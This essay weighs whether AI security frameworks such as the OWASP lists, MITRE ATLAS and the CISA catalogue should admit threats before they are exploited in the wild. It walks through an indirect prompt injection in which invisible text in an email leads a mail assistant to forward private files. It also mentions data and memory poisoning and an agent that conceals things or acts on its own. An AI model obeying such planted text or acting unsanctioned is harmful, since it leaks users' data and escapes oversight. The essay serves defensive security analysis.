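# Should AI security frameworks list attacks before they are seen in the wild?

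## How a threat gets into an AI security framework

An AI security framework is a published catalogue, ranked list or set of controls that developers and security teams use to decide which threats to AI systems to address first. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of ten risks for applications built on large language models. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the US government, keeps a larger catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. Some entries are included because someone has suffered the attack, and others because researchers have shown that it could work. Security professionals disagree about how much weight to give such demonstrations.

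Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads their mail, searches their files and sends messages for them. An outsider emails one employee a routine note about an invoice. Below the note, the outsider adds a line in characters that the screen does not show, telling the assistant to find the employee's private files and forward them to the outsider's address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden line along with everything else, treats it as an instruction and sends the files, even though the employee has not clicked on anything.

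The editors of a framework might list an attack once a researcher has made it work in a laboratory. Or they might wait until hired testers have carried it out on an AI assistant that a real company uses, or until a criminal has.

### Attacks on the model and ordinary flaws

Threat, vulnerability, attack technique and incident mean different things in this section. A threat is the possibility that someone will do harm, such as an outsider using the assistant to get private files out. A vulnerability is the weakness that makes this possible, which here is that the assistant cannot reliably tell its user's wishes from text in the mail. An attack technique is the method. MITRE ATT&CK is MITRE's older catalogue of intrusions into ordinary computer networks. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page defines a technique as how an adversary reaches a goal, and a procedure as one adversary's particular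 way of carrying out a technique. Hiding instructions in an email is a technique, and this outsider's invoice note, with its particular invisible characters, is a procedure. An incident is an event that happened to a particular person or organization on a particular date, so many companies can run vulnerable assistants for years without one.

The email attack is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Cohesity, a data-protection company, distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker is the user and types the instructions, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants them in content that the model will read later. The email is indirect, and it works because the model receives the employee's request and the outsider's message as one run of text. SQL injection is similar in that an attacker slips database commands into a web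 form, but those commands have a fixed grammar that software can check. As Cohesity points out, a prompt injection exploits the model's understanding of language, and there is no comparable grammar to check it against.

In data poisoning, an attacker usually tampers with a model's training data so that the finished model misbehaves, perhaps only when it meets a certain phrase. In a related attack, the attacker instead corrupts the documents that a deployed model looks up when it answers questions. The security firm Intrinsec's *LLM Threat Atlas* (2026), a survey of attacks on language-model systems, lists this as knowledge-base poisoning.

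The assistant in the example is also an agent, a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending email or running code. A model that could only write summaries might have been fooled by the same hidden line, but it could not have forwarded a file. OWASP keeps separate lists for language models and agents. According to a summary by the software vendor Respan, the language-model list covers a model that serves as a component of an application, and the agent list applies once the model has tools, memory and downstream effects. The email attack falls roughly on the boundary, as many real cases do, and OWASP advises reading both lists.

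All of these attacks are AI-specific because they work through the model's behavior or its training. An attacker could also get the same files through a conventional flaw, which is a weakness that any software can have. For example, if the assistant's vendor leaves the storage server open to the internet without a password, anyone who finds the address can copy everything without having to fool a model. Such a flaw is still conventional when it occurs in an AI product.

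Anyone compiling a security framework for AI products has to decide how much space to give AI-specific and conventional threats, and counting reports may help less than it seems to. Intrinsec judges tool and agent abuse and supply-chain attacks (on the outside models, packages and servers a product depends on) to be the most important current risks for companies, because it found the most public reports about them. The first is AI-specific and the second largely conventional. But Intrinsec counted real incidents and research cases together, so its count doesn't show whether attackers or researchers made those two areas prominent.

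### Getting on the list, and getting to the top of it

A framework's editors decide whether to include a threat (admission) and how high to rank it (ranking). An argument about one decision is easy to mistake for an argument about the other.

MITRE's ATT&CK lists techniques that intruders use but does not rank them. Its matrix for company networks held 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the October 2026 release, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). No organization can prepare for all of them equally, so a separate MITRE project, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's Sightings Ecosystem, gathers anonymous reports of detections from defenders to establish how often, when and where the techniques are used.

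A top-ten list combines the decision to include a risk with the decision about how high to rank it. Because the list has only ten places, including one risk means leaving out another, and readers will naturally assume the first entry is the most serious. Prompt injection is first on OWASP's language-model list for the third year in a row, despite a fairly low number of recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Someone could object to that ranking without wanting prompt injection removed from the list.

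A person can consistently favor anticipatory listing (on reasoning, research or demonstration) for admission and evidence-driven listing (on documented malicious use or recorded harm) for rank. A security chief who has read a sound laboratory report of the email attack may want it listed at once, because her developers are designing an assistant this month and can still decide what it may send without asking. She may also want it ranked below the open storage server until somebody's files have actually been taken this way. A colleague could prefer the reverse, requiring a documented attack before a threat gets any entry, then having experts order the entries by the damage they expect, regardless of how often each attack occurs. "Early or late" is therefore too coarse a description of anyone's position, because it doesn't separate admission from rank.

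### Feasible, demonstrated, realized

In September 2025, MITRE added a field called technique maturity to the data behind ATLAS to grade the evidence for each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. A technique is feasible if someone has shown it to work in a research or academic setting. It is demonstrated if it has worked in a red team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, or in some other demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. It is realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

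The email attack could reach the first level through a laboratory test. A research group gives a language model a mock mailbox and a forwarding function, feeds it messages containing hidden instructions, and counts how often it follows them. If it does so in 40 of 100 trials, the group has shown that this model has the weakness under these conditions. The result may not apply to a commercial assistant, which may filter incoming mail or ask the user before sending anything outside the company.

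A red team closes part of that gap by attacking an assistant as companies really run it. The closest documented red-team example to the email attack is an ATLAS case study from Zenity Labs, the research arm of a firm that specializes in securing AI agents. The target is Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office assistant. An employee asks it for a vendor's bank details, and an outsider who controls no account inside the company gets it to give a fraudulent answer. The attacker wants a payment instead of files, but in both cases an outsider steers an assistant that acts with an insider's access. Such a test doesn't show whether any criminal would bother, because testers choose their target, take as long as they like, and don't need the attack to make money.

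The third level requires someone to send the message in a real attack. ATT&CK includes a description close to the invoice note. In a passage on invisible characters, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces, MITRE writes that some adversaries may use them to embed prompt injections in emails or documents that look harmless. But MITRE's sentence is about what adversaries may do and includes no victim or stolen file, so it isn't a record of the whole attack, from hidden line to forwarded documents.

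The level also depends on how broadly the editors define the entry. A single malicious prompt injection against a shop's chatbot is enough to make an entry for "prompt injection" realized, but not an entry for "hidden email text that makes an assistant forward files". None of the three levels measures harm or frequency. A realized attack may have happened once and harmed nobody, while one that only red teams have carried out could do ruinous damage if a malicious attacker used it.

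### What each body asks for

ATT&CK has the strictest rule for admitting entries on the basis of adversary behavior. MITRE started the catalogue in 2013 to record what persistent intruders did inside Windows networks, and used it to test whether sensors could detect that behavior. On ATT&CK's *Contribute* page, MITRE rules out hypothetical techniques, proofs of concept that exist only in a laboratory, and behavior that only red teams have shown. Anyone proposing a technique must supply references or other evidence showing where real adversaries used it.

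MITRE has not always put it so firmly. In the catalogue's design paper, MITRE (2020) sorted evidence of use into four grades. Use could be reported in public, or reported only in private while the technique itself was publicly known. It could be underreported, meaning the editors had circumstantial signs of use but no open account. The last grade, "unreported", covered new offensive research with no known use by any adversary. The editors could still choose to include an unreported technique if it seemed useful enough and adversaries seemed likely to take it up, because adversaries had been known to adopt published techniques. According to the MITRE ATT&CK FAQ, the editors still draw on public research that is close to what adversaries commonly do, because new methods often come into real use quickly. This is hard to reconcile with the page for contributors. The stricter wording there is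 probably the better guide to what a newcomer can get accepted, but the editors of the best-known evidence-driven catalogue have also seen reason to list some techniques before anyone is known to have used them.

An attack's absence from ATT&CK is weak evidence that it is imaginary. The 2020 paper uses SQL injection as an example. Everyone agreed that it was common and that intruders used it to break into web servers, but MITRE didn't give it a separate entry. It placed SQL injection under a broader technique, the exploitation of public-facing applications, because it was one variety of an attack the catalogue already covered.

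The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue for a narrower purpose, which is to tell organizations which flaws to repair first. A binding directive has required federal civilian agencies to repair the listed flaws by set deadlines. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for listing a flaw. The flaw must have a number in the CVE list, the public register of known vulnerabilities, there must be reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in the wild, and there must be a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor.

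Under CISA's second condition, a failed attempt counts as exploitation, and so does an attack on a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to attract intruders. Scanning for the flaw, security research, and publishing working attack code do not count. CISA accepts that public code can make an attack more likely, but says it does not show that one has occurred or will occur. A flaw meets the condition only if someone with hostile intent has tried to exploit it, regardless of how easily others could do the same.

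OWASP's older and better-known list, the Top 10 for web applications, uses a different kind of evidence. For the 2025 edition, OWASP (2025) collected test results on more than 2.8 million applications and calculated the share that had each type of weakness at least once. This measures how common a flaw is in software, not whether attackers use it, so "data-driven" means something different here than it would at CISA. OWASP combined prevalence with scores for ease of exploitation and impact, which it took from public vulnerability records. That helps to explain why Broken Access Control, which affected an average of 3.73% of tested applications, ranks first while Cryptographic Failures, at 3.80%, ranks fourth.

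Eight of the ten categories come from the data. OWASP chooses the other two through a survey of practitioners because the data reflect the past. After researchers find a new kind of weakness, someone has to devise a test for it, and the test has to be added to the tools that companies run on thousands of applications. This can take years, and for some risks a reliable test may never exist. Software Supply Chain Failures, in third place, for example, has the fewest occurrences in the data, which OWASP attributes to the difficulty of testing for it. Yet survey respondents voted overwhelmingly for it as a top concern, and the recorded vulnerabilities in the category have the highest average scores for exploitation and impact.

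ATLAS is structured like ATT&CK but has a lower threshold for adding threats. According to Rubinlake's review, *MITRE ATLAS Assess*, MITRE says the catalogue is based on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups. Its maturity levels suggest that it also accepts results from research settings, since one level is labelled "feasible". A security company's research can strongly influence what is added. Zenity says it worked with MITRE to add the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques about agents, based on its own research and other published work.

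In the 2020 design paper, MITRE considered fields with little intelligence on adversaries, either because nobody collects it or because no adversaries are active yet. It expected that an ATT&CK-style catalogue for such a field might need "significant amounts of theoretical or red team-derived behaviors". MITRE thought this catalogue could be valid and useful, though it would not be an ATT&CK model. Its example was building control systems, but the description also fits AI systems quite well.

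OWASP's language-model list began from expert opinion. *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts and, for the first time, research on thousands of real incidents. According to Invicti, a vendor that has compared the editions, the community vote is still the main basis for the list, and incident data now serves as a weighted check.

| Framework | What gets a threat in | Is a working demonstration enough? | Order of entries |
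|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATT&CK | Documented use by real adversaries | No, under the rule for contributors | None |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue | A CVE number, reliable evidence of active exploitation and a clear remedy | No | None |
| OWASP Top 10 for web applications (2025) | Test data for eight categories, a practitioner survey for two | It can be, if it persuades enough survey respondents | First to tenth |
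| MITRE ATLAS | Observed attacks, red-team demonstrations and research results | Yes | None, but a maturity level for each technique |
| OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications (2026) | A practitioner vote, with incident data as a check | It can be, if it persuades enough voters | First to tenth |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that names and classifies the attacks researchers have described. It can therefore include attacks that have not been seen in the wild.

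Under these rules, the email attack would enter the various lists years apart, if it entered all of them. A good laboratory result would be enough for ATLAS, and OWASP's voters have included prompt injection on their list from the start. MITRE's editors would want evidence that a real adversary had used the attack before adding it to ATT&CK. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue might not include it even after a theft, because CISA lists numbered flaws in particular products and defines exploitation as running malicious code without the owner's permission. A plain English sentence that gets an assistant to use its own mail function does not fit that definition well. If CISA did accept it, and the vendor had issued a fix, the entry would cover only that assistant. Another company's assistant could be vulnerable to the same email, but listing it would require a separate number, evidence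 of an attack on it, and its own fix.

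## The case for listing attacks before they are seen

Supporters give four arguments for listing the invoice attack while it is still a laboratory result. The arguments are independent, so each needs its own objection.

### What the design already shows

Supporters think a weakness that is visible in a system's design should be listed before anyone exploits it, just as an engineer who sees from the drawings that a balcony is too weak shouldn't wait for it to fall. They think prompt injection is such a weakness, because the model reads an employee's request and an outsider's email as one run of text.

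Database programmers had much the same problem with SQL injection, and they have a reliable fix, the parameterized query. The program first sends the database a command with a blank in it, then sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. By then the database has worked out what the command is, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as plain text, even if it looks like a command. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, a company that issues digital certificates, told ReversingLabs, a software security firm, that language models have no equivalent, so "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero". If he is right, anyone who knows how the office assistant reads mail already knows that the invoice attack can work. A real theft would also show that somebody was willing to try it.

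Gary McGraw, co-author of *Building Secure Software* (2001), uses a method based on this kind of reasoning. In an architectural risk analysis, the analyst breaks a system's design into parts and asks what could go wrong in each, without starting from a record of attacks. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) divided a generic machine-learning system into nine components, from raw data in the world, through the training datasets and learning algorithm, to the finished model and its outputs. They listed the risks in each component, 78 in all, with controls that might reduce them, and only then turned to known attacks. An engineer can match the parts of her own product to the nine components and start from the risks listed for each.

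One risk to raw data is insecure storage. The usual remedy is to control who has access, but McGraw and colleagues point out that this isn't really feasible when the data come from public sources. If a developer trains a model on web pages, people who can edit those pages can influence what it learns. Developers can recognize this risk before any incident occurs.

They also list the risk of a loop, in which a model's output returns to it as input. They mention a rumor that this happened in the early days of Google's translation service, when pages it had translated turned up among its training texts. That story involves no attacker, and McGraw notes in slides on the same work that security risks sometimes don't require one. A framework that admits only documented attacks would leave out this risk.

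In January 2024, BIML published a similar analysis of large language models, listing 81 risks. When Rik Farrow interviewed McGraw about it for the computing association USENIX, McGraw was scathing about people who try the known attacks on a new system, find nothing and declare it secure. "You cannot pen test your way to security," he said, referring to penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break in. A clean result shows only that the attempted attacks failed, and the design may still have a weakness that nobody has thought of attacking.

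One objection is that a weakness can be real and still not be worth much effort. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) surveys attacks on machine learning and the limited evidence that anyone uses them. It concludes that many of these threats do not justify making the model itself robust. Current defenses are expensive and make models less accurate, and often either an attack is unlikely or a control outside the model would work better. The survey is about the average organization, and it also covers cases where robustness is worthwhile.

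This is a good argument against buying a particular defense but a weaker one against listing the threat, because a company can't choose the simpler control if it hasn't been told what to control. For the office assistant, the simpler control is to make it ask before it sends anything outside the company, which doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. But the objection does count against a high rank, because reasoning from a design can show that an attack is possible but not that it is more likely than the other nine on the list.

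The method can also miss attacks. McGraw and colleagues' top ten risks from 2020 do not include prompt injection by name. The closest is their first, adversarial examples, where an attacker makes small changes to an input so that the model classifies it wrongly. Their diagram had a box for inputs, where prompt injection would fit, but someone still had to think of the attack.

### Reaching designers in time

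According to Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*, most earlier work on securing machine learning focused on protecting systems that were already running. McGraw's group addressed engineers who had not yet built their systems. At that stage, a developer can quickly decide that a mail assistant will read one mailbox and write only to colleagues. A year after launch, customers may rely on an assistant that searches every file and writes to anyone, and removing those abilities would disrupt their work.

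If a framework lists only attacks that have been seen in the wild, the designers of the first vulnerable products can't learn of the danger from it, because attackers can't exploit a product in the wild until a company has deployed it. Designers of the second generation can, and an editor who prefers to wait for evidence might reply that most products belong to that generation or a later one. That reply is reasonable in a slow-moving field, but it is weaker when many companies are designing their first agents at the same time.

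McGraw and colleagues support the argument with the history of ordinary software. In the 1990s, hackers exposed bugs in everyday systems while companies were moving those systems onto the internet. Developers fixed the bugs one by one, an approach that became known as "penetrate and patch". Each fix felt like progress, so the field took several years to turn seriously to designing software to be secure from the start. The history is persuasive, but it doesn't measure how much work a late redesign takes. If an assistant's permissions sit in a settings file, the redesign might be quite easy.

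A more serious difficulty is that early advice may be wrong. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's language-model list, told ReversingLabs that when the list first appeared, prompt injection felt comparable to SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid with enough care. He now says this assumption was false. A designer who believed it in 2023 could reasonably have spent her budget on filtering the assistant's inputs, then given it full access to the file store. The 2026 edition tells developers to assume that someone will fool the model and to make sure that nothing critical breaks when it happens. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, says the previous edition still held out some hope that a model could resist being fooled. OWASP's volunteers named the right weakness at the start but took about three years to settle on what to do about it, and on this argument those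 were the years when designers most needed to know. Still, designers would probably not have done better with no warning, because they would have had even less reason to limit the assistant's powers.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts more generally that anyone can approve an agent in advance. Traditional software is fixed, so someone can review it and sign off, but an agent produces its behavior afresh on every run. McGraw distrusts testing and wants engineers to study the design, whereas Maccherone would put the effort into noticing failures quickly and letting the system adapt. Hayes's answer seems better for an agent like the mail assistant, because its permissions can stay fixed even when its behavior does not. If a fooled agent can reach one record instead of the whole database, he says, "you've turned a breach into a log entry". Somebody has to set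 that limit before the agent is fooled.

### A name to file cases under

Suppose the invoice attack happens at three companies in the same month. One records it as a data leak, another as email fraud and the third as a software fault, so nobody notices that the attacks were the same. If security teams already have a name for the attack, they can report it, search for it and count it. Supporters of early listing can therefore argue that even an editor who relies on evidence depends on their work, because someone has to define a category before anyone can record cases under it.

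The way people keep the records gives some support for this. *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents* is a running table of attacks on agents that OWASP volunteers maintain. In an earlier version, they sorted the cases by the project's own taxonomy of agent threats. In the later version, they use the codes of the agentic top ten, so AgentSmith, a June 2025 case involving stolen API keys (credentials that programs use to log in to services), comes under ASI04, supply-chain vulnerabilities. A larger public index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, has more than 7,000 entries, each with the matching categories from OWASP's lists and ATLAS.

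But an attack can be named without appearing in a top ten. OWASP's volunteers were sorting agent cases by their taxonomy before they had a ranked list of agent risks, and NIST's taxonomy names attacks without ranking them by priority. The argument for naming attacks early supports including them in a catalogue, but gives little reason to rank them highly.

Category names also affect the count. The invoice attack is a prompt injection, but whoever reports it could just as well file it as a disclosure of sensitive information or as a case of an agent with too much power, and that choice determines which total goes up. A popular label may collect cases partly because people remember it, and the editors who made it popular can then cite the total in its support.

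### Getting used to it

On 10 December 2025, the day OWASP announced its agentic list, the software developer Simon Willison blogged about *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. In his post of the same name, Willison (2025) worried that nobody could point to a headline case in which prompt injection had caused real economic harm, and wondered whether anyone would care without one.

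Rehberger took the phrase from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose idea has become a common explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An organization breaks one of its safety rules and nothing bad happens. It breaks the rule again, and after a while breaking it becomes normal practice. Schneier (2016), who applied the idea to computer security, stressed that this happens gradually and that everyone involved knows better.

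Rehberger argues that companies are forgetting not to rely on a language model's output, especially when an attacker may have written part of its input. They let the output trigger actions that matter. Because this usually goes well, he writes, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" and relax their guard or drop human review.

With the mail assistant, this might start with a box asking the employee to approve each message. After a few hundred harmless approvals she clicks without reading, and eventually the vendor removes the box because customers find it annoying. If prompt injection is on a recognized list, the security chief can at least cite that listing to the people who want the box removed. On this view, ranking by incidents could make the problem worse, because a year with few incidents would push the threat down the list just as companies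 were becoming careless. The lack of incidents might also mean only that attackers are waiting until the systems are worth attacking.

This is weak evidence. Luu (2015), in *Normalization of deviance*, found the same pattern throughout the software industry, but he relied on anecdotes from his own career. People study Challenger because it was destroyed, and there is no comparable literature on the many safety rules that organizations must have relaxed without regretting it. It's also hard to say what a company could observe that would count as reassurance if a year without attacks is a sign of growing danger.

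Listing an attack also does not ensure that vendors guard against it. Prompt injection was already first on OWASP's list when Rehberger wrote, and vendors had grown careless anyway. In Schneier's account, the people in charge of the shuttle had repeatedly seen its flaw, without consequences, before the accident. The shuttle comparison is therefore a much better fit for an attack that researchers have repeatedly demonstrated than for one that nobody has tried.

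### How OWASP chose its entries

The first list for language models began less systematically than McGraw's. In the spring of 2023, Wilson found a good deal of research on AI security in general but little organized work on language models, as he recounts in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. He collected the available papers and blog posts and summarized them with ChatGPT. Eventually he gave ChatGPT a few examples from OWASP's list for web applications and asked it to draft a top ten for language models in a similar format. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, a founder of OWASP who had written its first top ten in 2001. Wilson did not tell him that the draft was mostly machine-generated, and Williams encouraged him.

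By Wilson's account, he drew the first candidates from what researchers had already written about, rather than taking a system apart to look for weaknesses, and he took the number ten from the web list. According to ReversingLabs, he said in 2026 that the risks had been purely theoretical at the time. He presumably meant that there were no recorded victims, since he had worked from published research. It would be unfair to judge the published list by that draft, because OWASP's leaders say that hundreds of practitioners have since weighed in on what matters most.

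The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) reported that over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies worked for more than a year on its agentic list of December 2025. A review board then evaluated the list, with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, among others. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the list's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), mention an early public draft and thousands of comments. Neither announcement describes a vote or a scoring formula, but both emphasize incidents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that they designed the entries to respond to risks that agents had already made visible, and that these "are not theoretical risks".

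| Entry | What goes wrong | Case that Sotiropoulos and colleagues name |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden prompts make an assistant leak data | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | An agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let an agent exceed its scope | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons components that an agent loads as it runs | GitHub MCP exploit |
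| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language leads an agent to run an attacker's code | AutoGPT RCE |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False memories change an agent's later behavior | Gemini Memory Attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect groups of agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | None |
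| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation gets a person to approve harm | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent conceals things or acts on its own | Replit meltdown |

Six entries have a named case and four have none, although the post describes all ten as things that have already happened. A named case isn't necessarily an attack, since the Replit case illustrates an agent going wrong by itself. OWASP's table puts exploits and incidents in the same column, so a researcher's working exploit can appear beside a real loss. Sotiropoulos says in the press release that the guidance is "grounded in real-world attacks", which describes some entries much better than others. The leaders evidently expected incidents to persuade readers more than foresight would. They could have defended an entry like ASI07 more openly by saying that companies should secure the messages between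 agents before anyone forges one.

### Where to stop

The hardest problem with listing attacks before they are seen is that the list has no natural end, whereas a record of observed attacks does. BIML found 78 risks in machine learning generally and then 81 in language models alone. SRI's *LLM risks from A to Z* describes another attempt to cover every potential cyber risk around language models. Researchers spent more than a year on over a thousand papers and ended with more than 25 threats. A gap that wide suggests that the total depends heavily on how finely the analyst divides the risks.

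Long lists are also hard to use. Adam Shostack, in *Threat Model Thursday*, welcomed the 2020 analysis as an important step but struggled with its 78 risks. The analysis lists data confidentiality and data storage separately, for example, though he expected the first to include the second. Some entries are things an attacker might do, while others, such as legal trouble, are closer to consequences. He wanted to know when and how anyone was supposed to work through them all. He called these challenges rather than fatal flaws. McGraw and colleagues also describe the list as "somewhat dauntingly large".

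McGraw's method does set a limit, because the analyst is finished once she has examined every component in the diagram, but it doesn't limit how many risks she lists for each one. For the shorter list, McGraw and colleagues considered the system as a whole and picked the ten risks they believed most important. OWASP also limits its list to ten entries and relies on expert judgment to choose them. A fixed length keeps a list readable, but it isn't a standard of evidence, since the list would have ten entries whether four threats deserved attention or forty did.

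A better rule is the one behind the "feasible" level in ATLAS, which requires that somebody has made the attack work. Anyone can imagine an attack, but a demonstration takes effort and can fail. The invoice attack would pass. But editors would have to give up part of what McGraw wants, since a risk that an analyst has just derived from a diagram has not been demonstrated yet, and a risk without an attacker may never be. The list would also reflect the interests of researchers, because they choose what to demonstrate. McGraw and colleagues saw this danger in 2020. Although they ranked adversarial examples as the top risk, they complained that the press was covering spectacular theoretical attacks on machine learning as breathlessly as it had once covered software bugs, and that attention to adversarial examples might be swamping other important risks.

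## The case for ranking threats by observed exploitation

People who would rank threats by observed exploitation share McGraw's worry about where security teams put their attention. If a team spends a month on an attack that nobody uses, it has a month less for the ones in use. Their evidence comes mostly from ordinary software, where companies have recorded attacks for years and can check which warnings came true.

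### More flaws than anyone can fix

In a typical month, companies leave most of their known vulnerabilities open. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies in which the median company repaired 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities a month, and a quarter repaired less than 6.6%.

The number of vulnerabilities disclosed each year has grown since then. The CVE list gained 25,068 entries in 2022. In 2026 it had gained more than 67,000 by mid-September, with 96,000 forecast for the year, according to IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026). AI is one cause of the increase. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that notable organizations published around 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record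 before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software flaws on its own.

Attackers use only a small share of published vulnerabilities. Jacobs and colleagues found, in six and a half years of records, exploitation attempts against 12,243 of the 192,035 vulnerabilities published by the end of 2022, or 6.4%. They counted every attempt, including those against machines that didn't have the flaw. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which is stricter, grew from 1,484 entries at the end of 2025 (SecurityWeek, *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries*) to 1,805 by November 2026 (0dayNews, *CISA KEV Additions by Month*). That is roughly half a percent of all published vulnerabilities.

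The exploited share is small on every count, but the exact percentage deserves some caution. More organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of new vulnerabilities without any change in what attackers do. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, shows new vulnerabilities and newly listed exploited ones side by side but never as a ratio.

Even among exploited flaws, most are exploited at only a small share of organizations. According to the Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half never turned up in more than one in 5,000 organizations, and fewer than 5% reached more than one in ten. So a team that knew which flaws attackers were using, and how widely, could safely postpone most of its repairs.

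### How a scoring system learns from attacks

Many teams have ranked flaws by severity instead. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each flaw out of ten by how easy it would be to exploit and how much damage that would do. The base score, the part most teams have, stays the same when somebody publishes attack code or starts using it.

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, complained that companies set their priorities mostly by subjective expert opinion, severity scores and incomplete data. They proposed estimating the chance of an attack from records of earlier attacks. The first EPSS model fitted in a spreadsheet and used 16 facts about each vulnerability, while the third, which they described in 2023, uses 1,477.

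It is based on a log of attempted attacks from four organizations that run sensors around the world, including honeypots. Most of these sensors recognize a known attack by its pattern, or signature. For each vulnerability on each day, the researchers recorded whether any sensor had detected an attempt. They then collected facts such as the vendor, the age of the flaw, the type of weakness, whether anyone had published attack code, and how much people were discussing the flaw on Twitter. They used these data to train a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The resulting model estimates the probability that a sensor will detect an attempt to exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days.

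Suppose a vendor announces a flaw in a mail server that nobody has attacked yet. If attack code then appears online, and attackers have usually gone after similar flaws once code was available, its EPSS score rises before the first attack. EPSS uses attacks on other flaws to determine which warning signs matter, which makes it a stronger approach than simply ranking threats by past losses.

For the main test, the researchers trained the model on data up to the end of October 2022 and scored every vulnerability as it stood on 1 December. They then checked the scores and several simpler rules against the exploitation attempts recorded over the following 30 days.

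| Rule for choosing what to fix | Share of all vulnerabilities to fix | Share of those that attackers then tried | Share of all attacked vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.7 or more | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Entry in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| Ready-made attack in Metasploit | About 1% | 60.5% | 14.9% |
| EPSS score of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |

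The catalogue row is the most direct evidence that past exploitation predicts future exploitation. Attackers tried to exploit more than half of the catalogued flaws within a month, compared with about one in fifteen of the most severe flaws. But a team that fixed only catalogued flaws would have missed 94% of the flaws under attack. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9* gives the same figure and warns against treating the catalogue as the definition of "exploited".

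Some criticisms of the catalogue's gaps go too far. BetaNews' *KEV catalog missing 88 percent of exploits* reports the firm Miggo Security's finding that the catalogue omits 88% of open-source vulnerabilities with exploits. But Miggo counted flaws for which attack code exists, whether or not anyone has used that code.

Metasploit is a toolkit of ready-made attacks that testers use and criminals can use too. In this test, its contents predicted the next month's attacks better than the official record of real exploitation did, which counts against the view that defenders learn little from demonstrations. But a Metasploit module is a finished tool that almost anyone can run, whereas a laboratory result may take a lot of work to repeat. Module writers may also choose flaws that attackers already like.

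Later versions of EPSS still outperform severity scores. Repairing every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or more would mean repairing 50.7% of all vulnerabilities, and would cover about three-quarters of those attacked in the following month, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. With EPSS, repairing 6% could cover the same share. The fifth version, announced for 15 June 2026, rates more than 318,000 vulnerabilities. On a measure where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect model gets 1, it scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*.

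Empirical Security is evaluating a model that it builds itself. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), an academic comparison of scoring systems, notes that the underlying data, the model and the code are not public. Outsiders can't rerun the training, but they can download each day's scores and check them against attacks they have seen themselves.

The 2023 tests show that attack data beat severity scores, which don't measure how likely an attack is. The larger problem in applying this result to AI frameworks is that the tests don't compare EPSS with a panel of experts asked what attackers will do next, which is closer to how OWASP chooses its entries. A group of about 170 experts also helped build EPSS by advising on what to predict and which facts to include.

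### The same argument in machine learning

Researchers in machine-learning security were arguing about realism well before language models became popular. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues published *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a critical review of work on adversarial examples. Much of that work assumed that an attacker could only make changes to an image that were too small for a person to notice. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers faced this limit. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over. They questioned the field's assumptions but did not measure how often anyone attacked a model.

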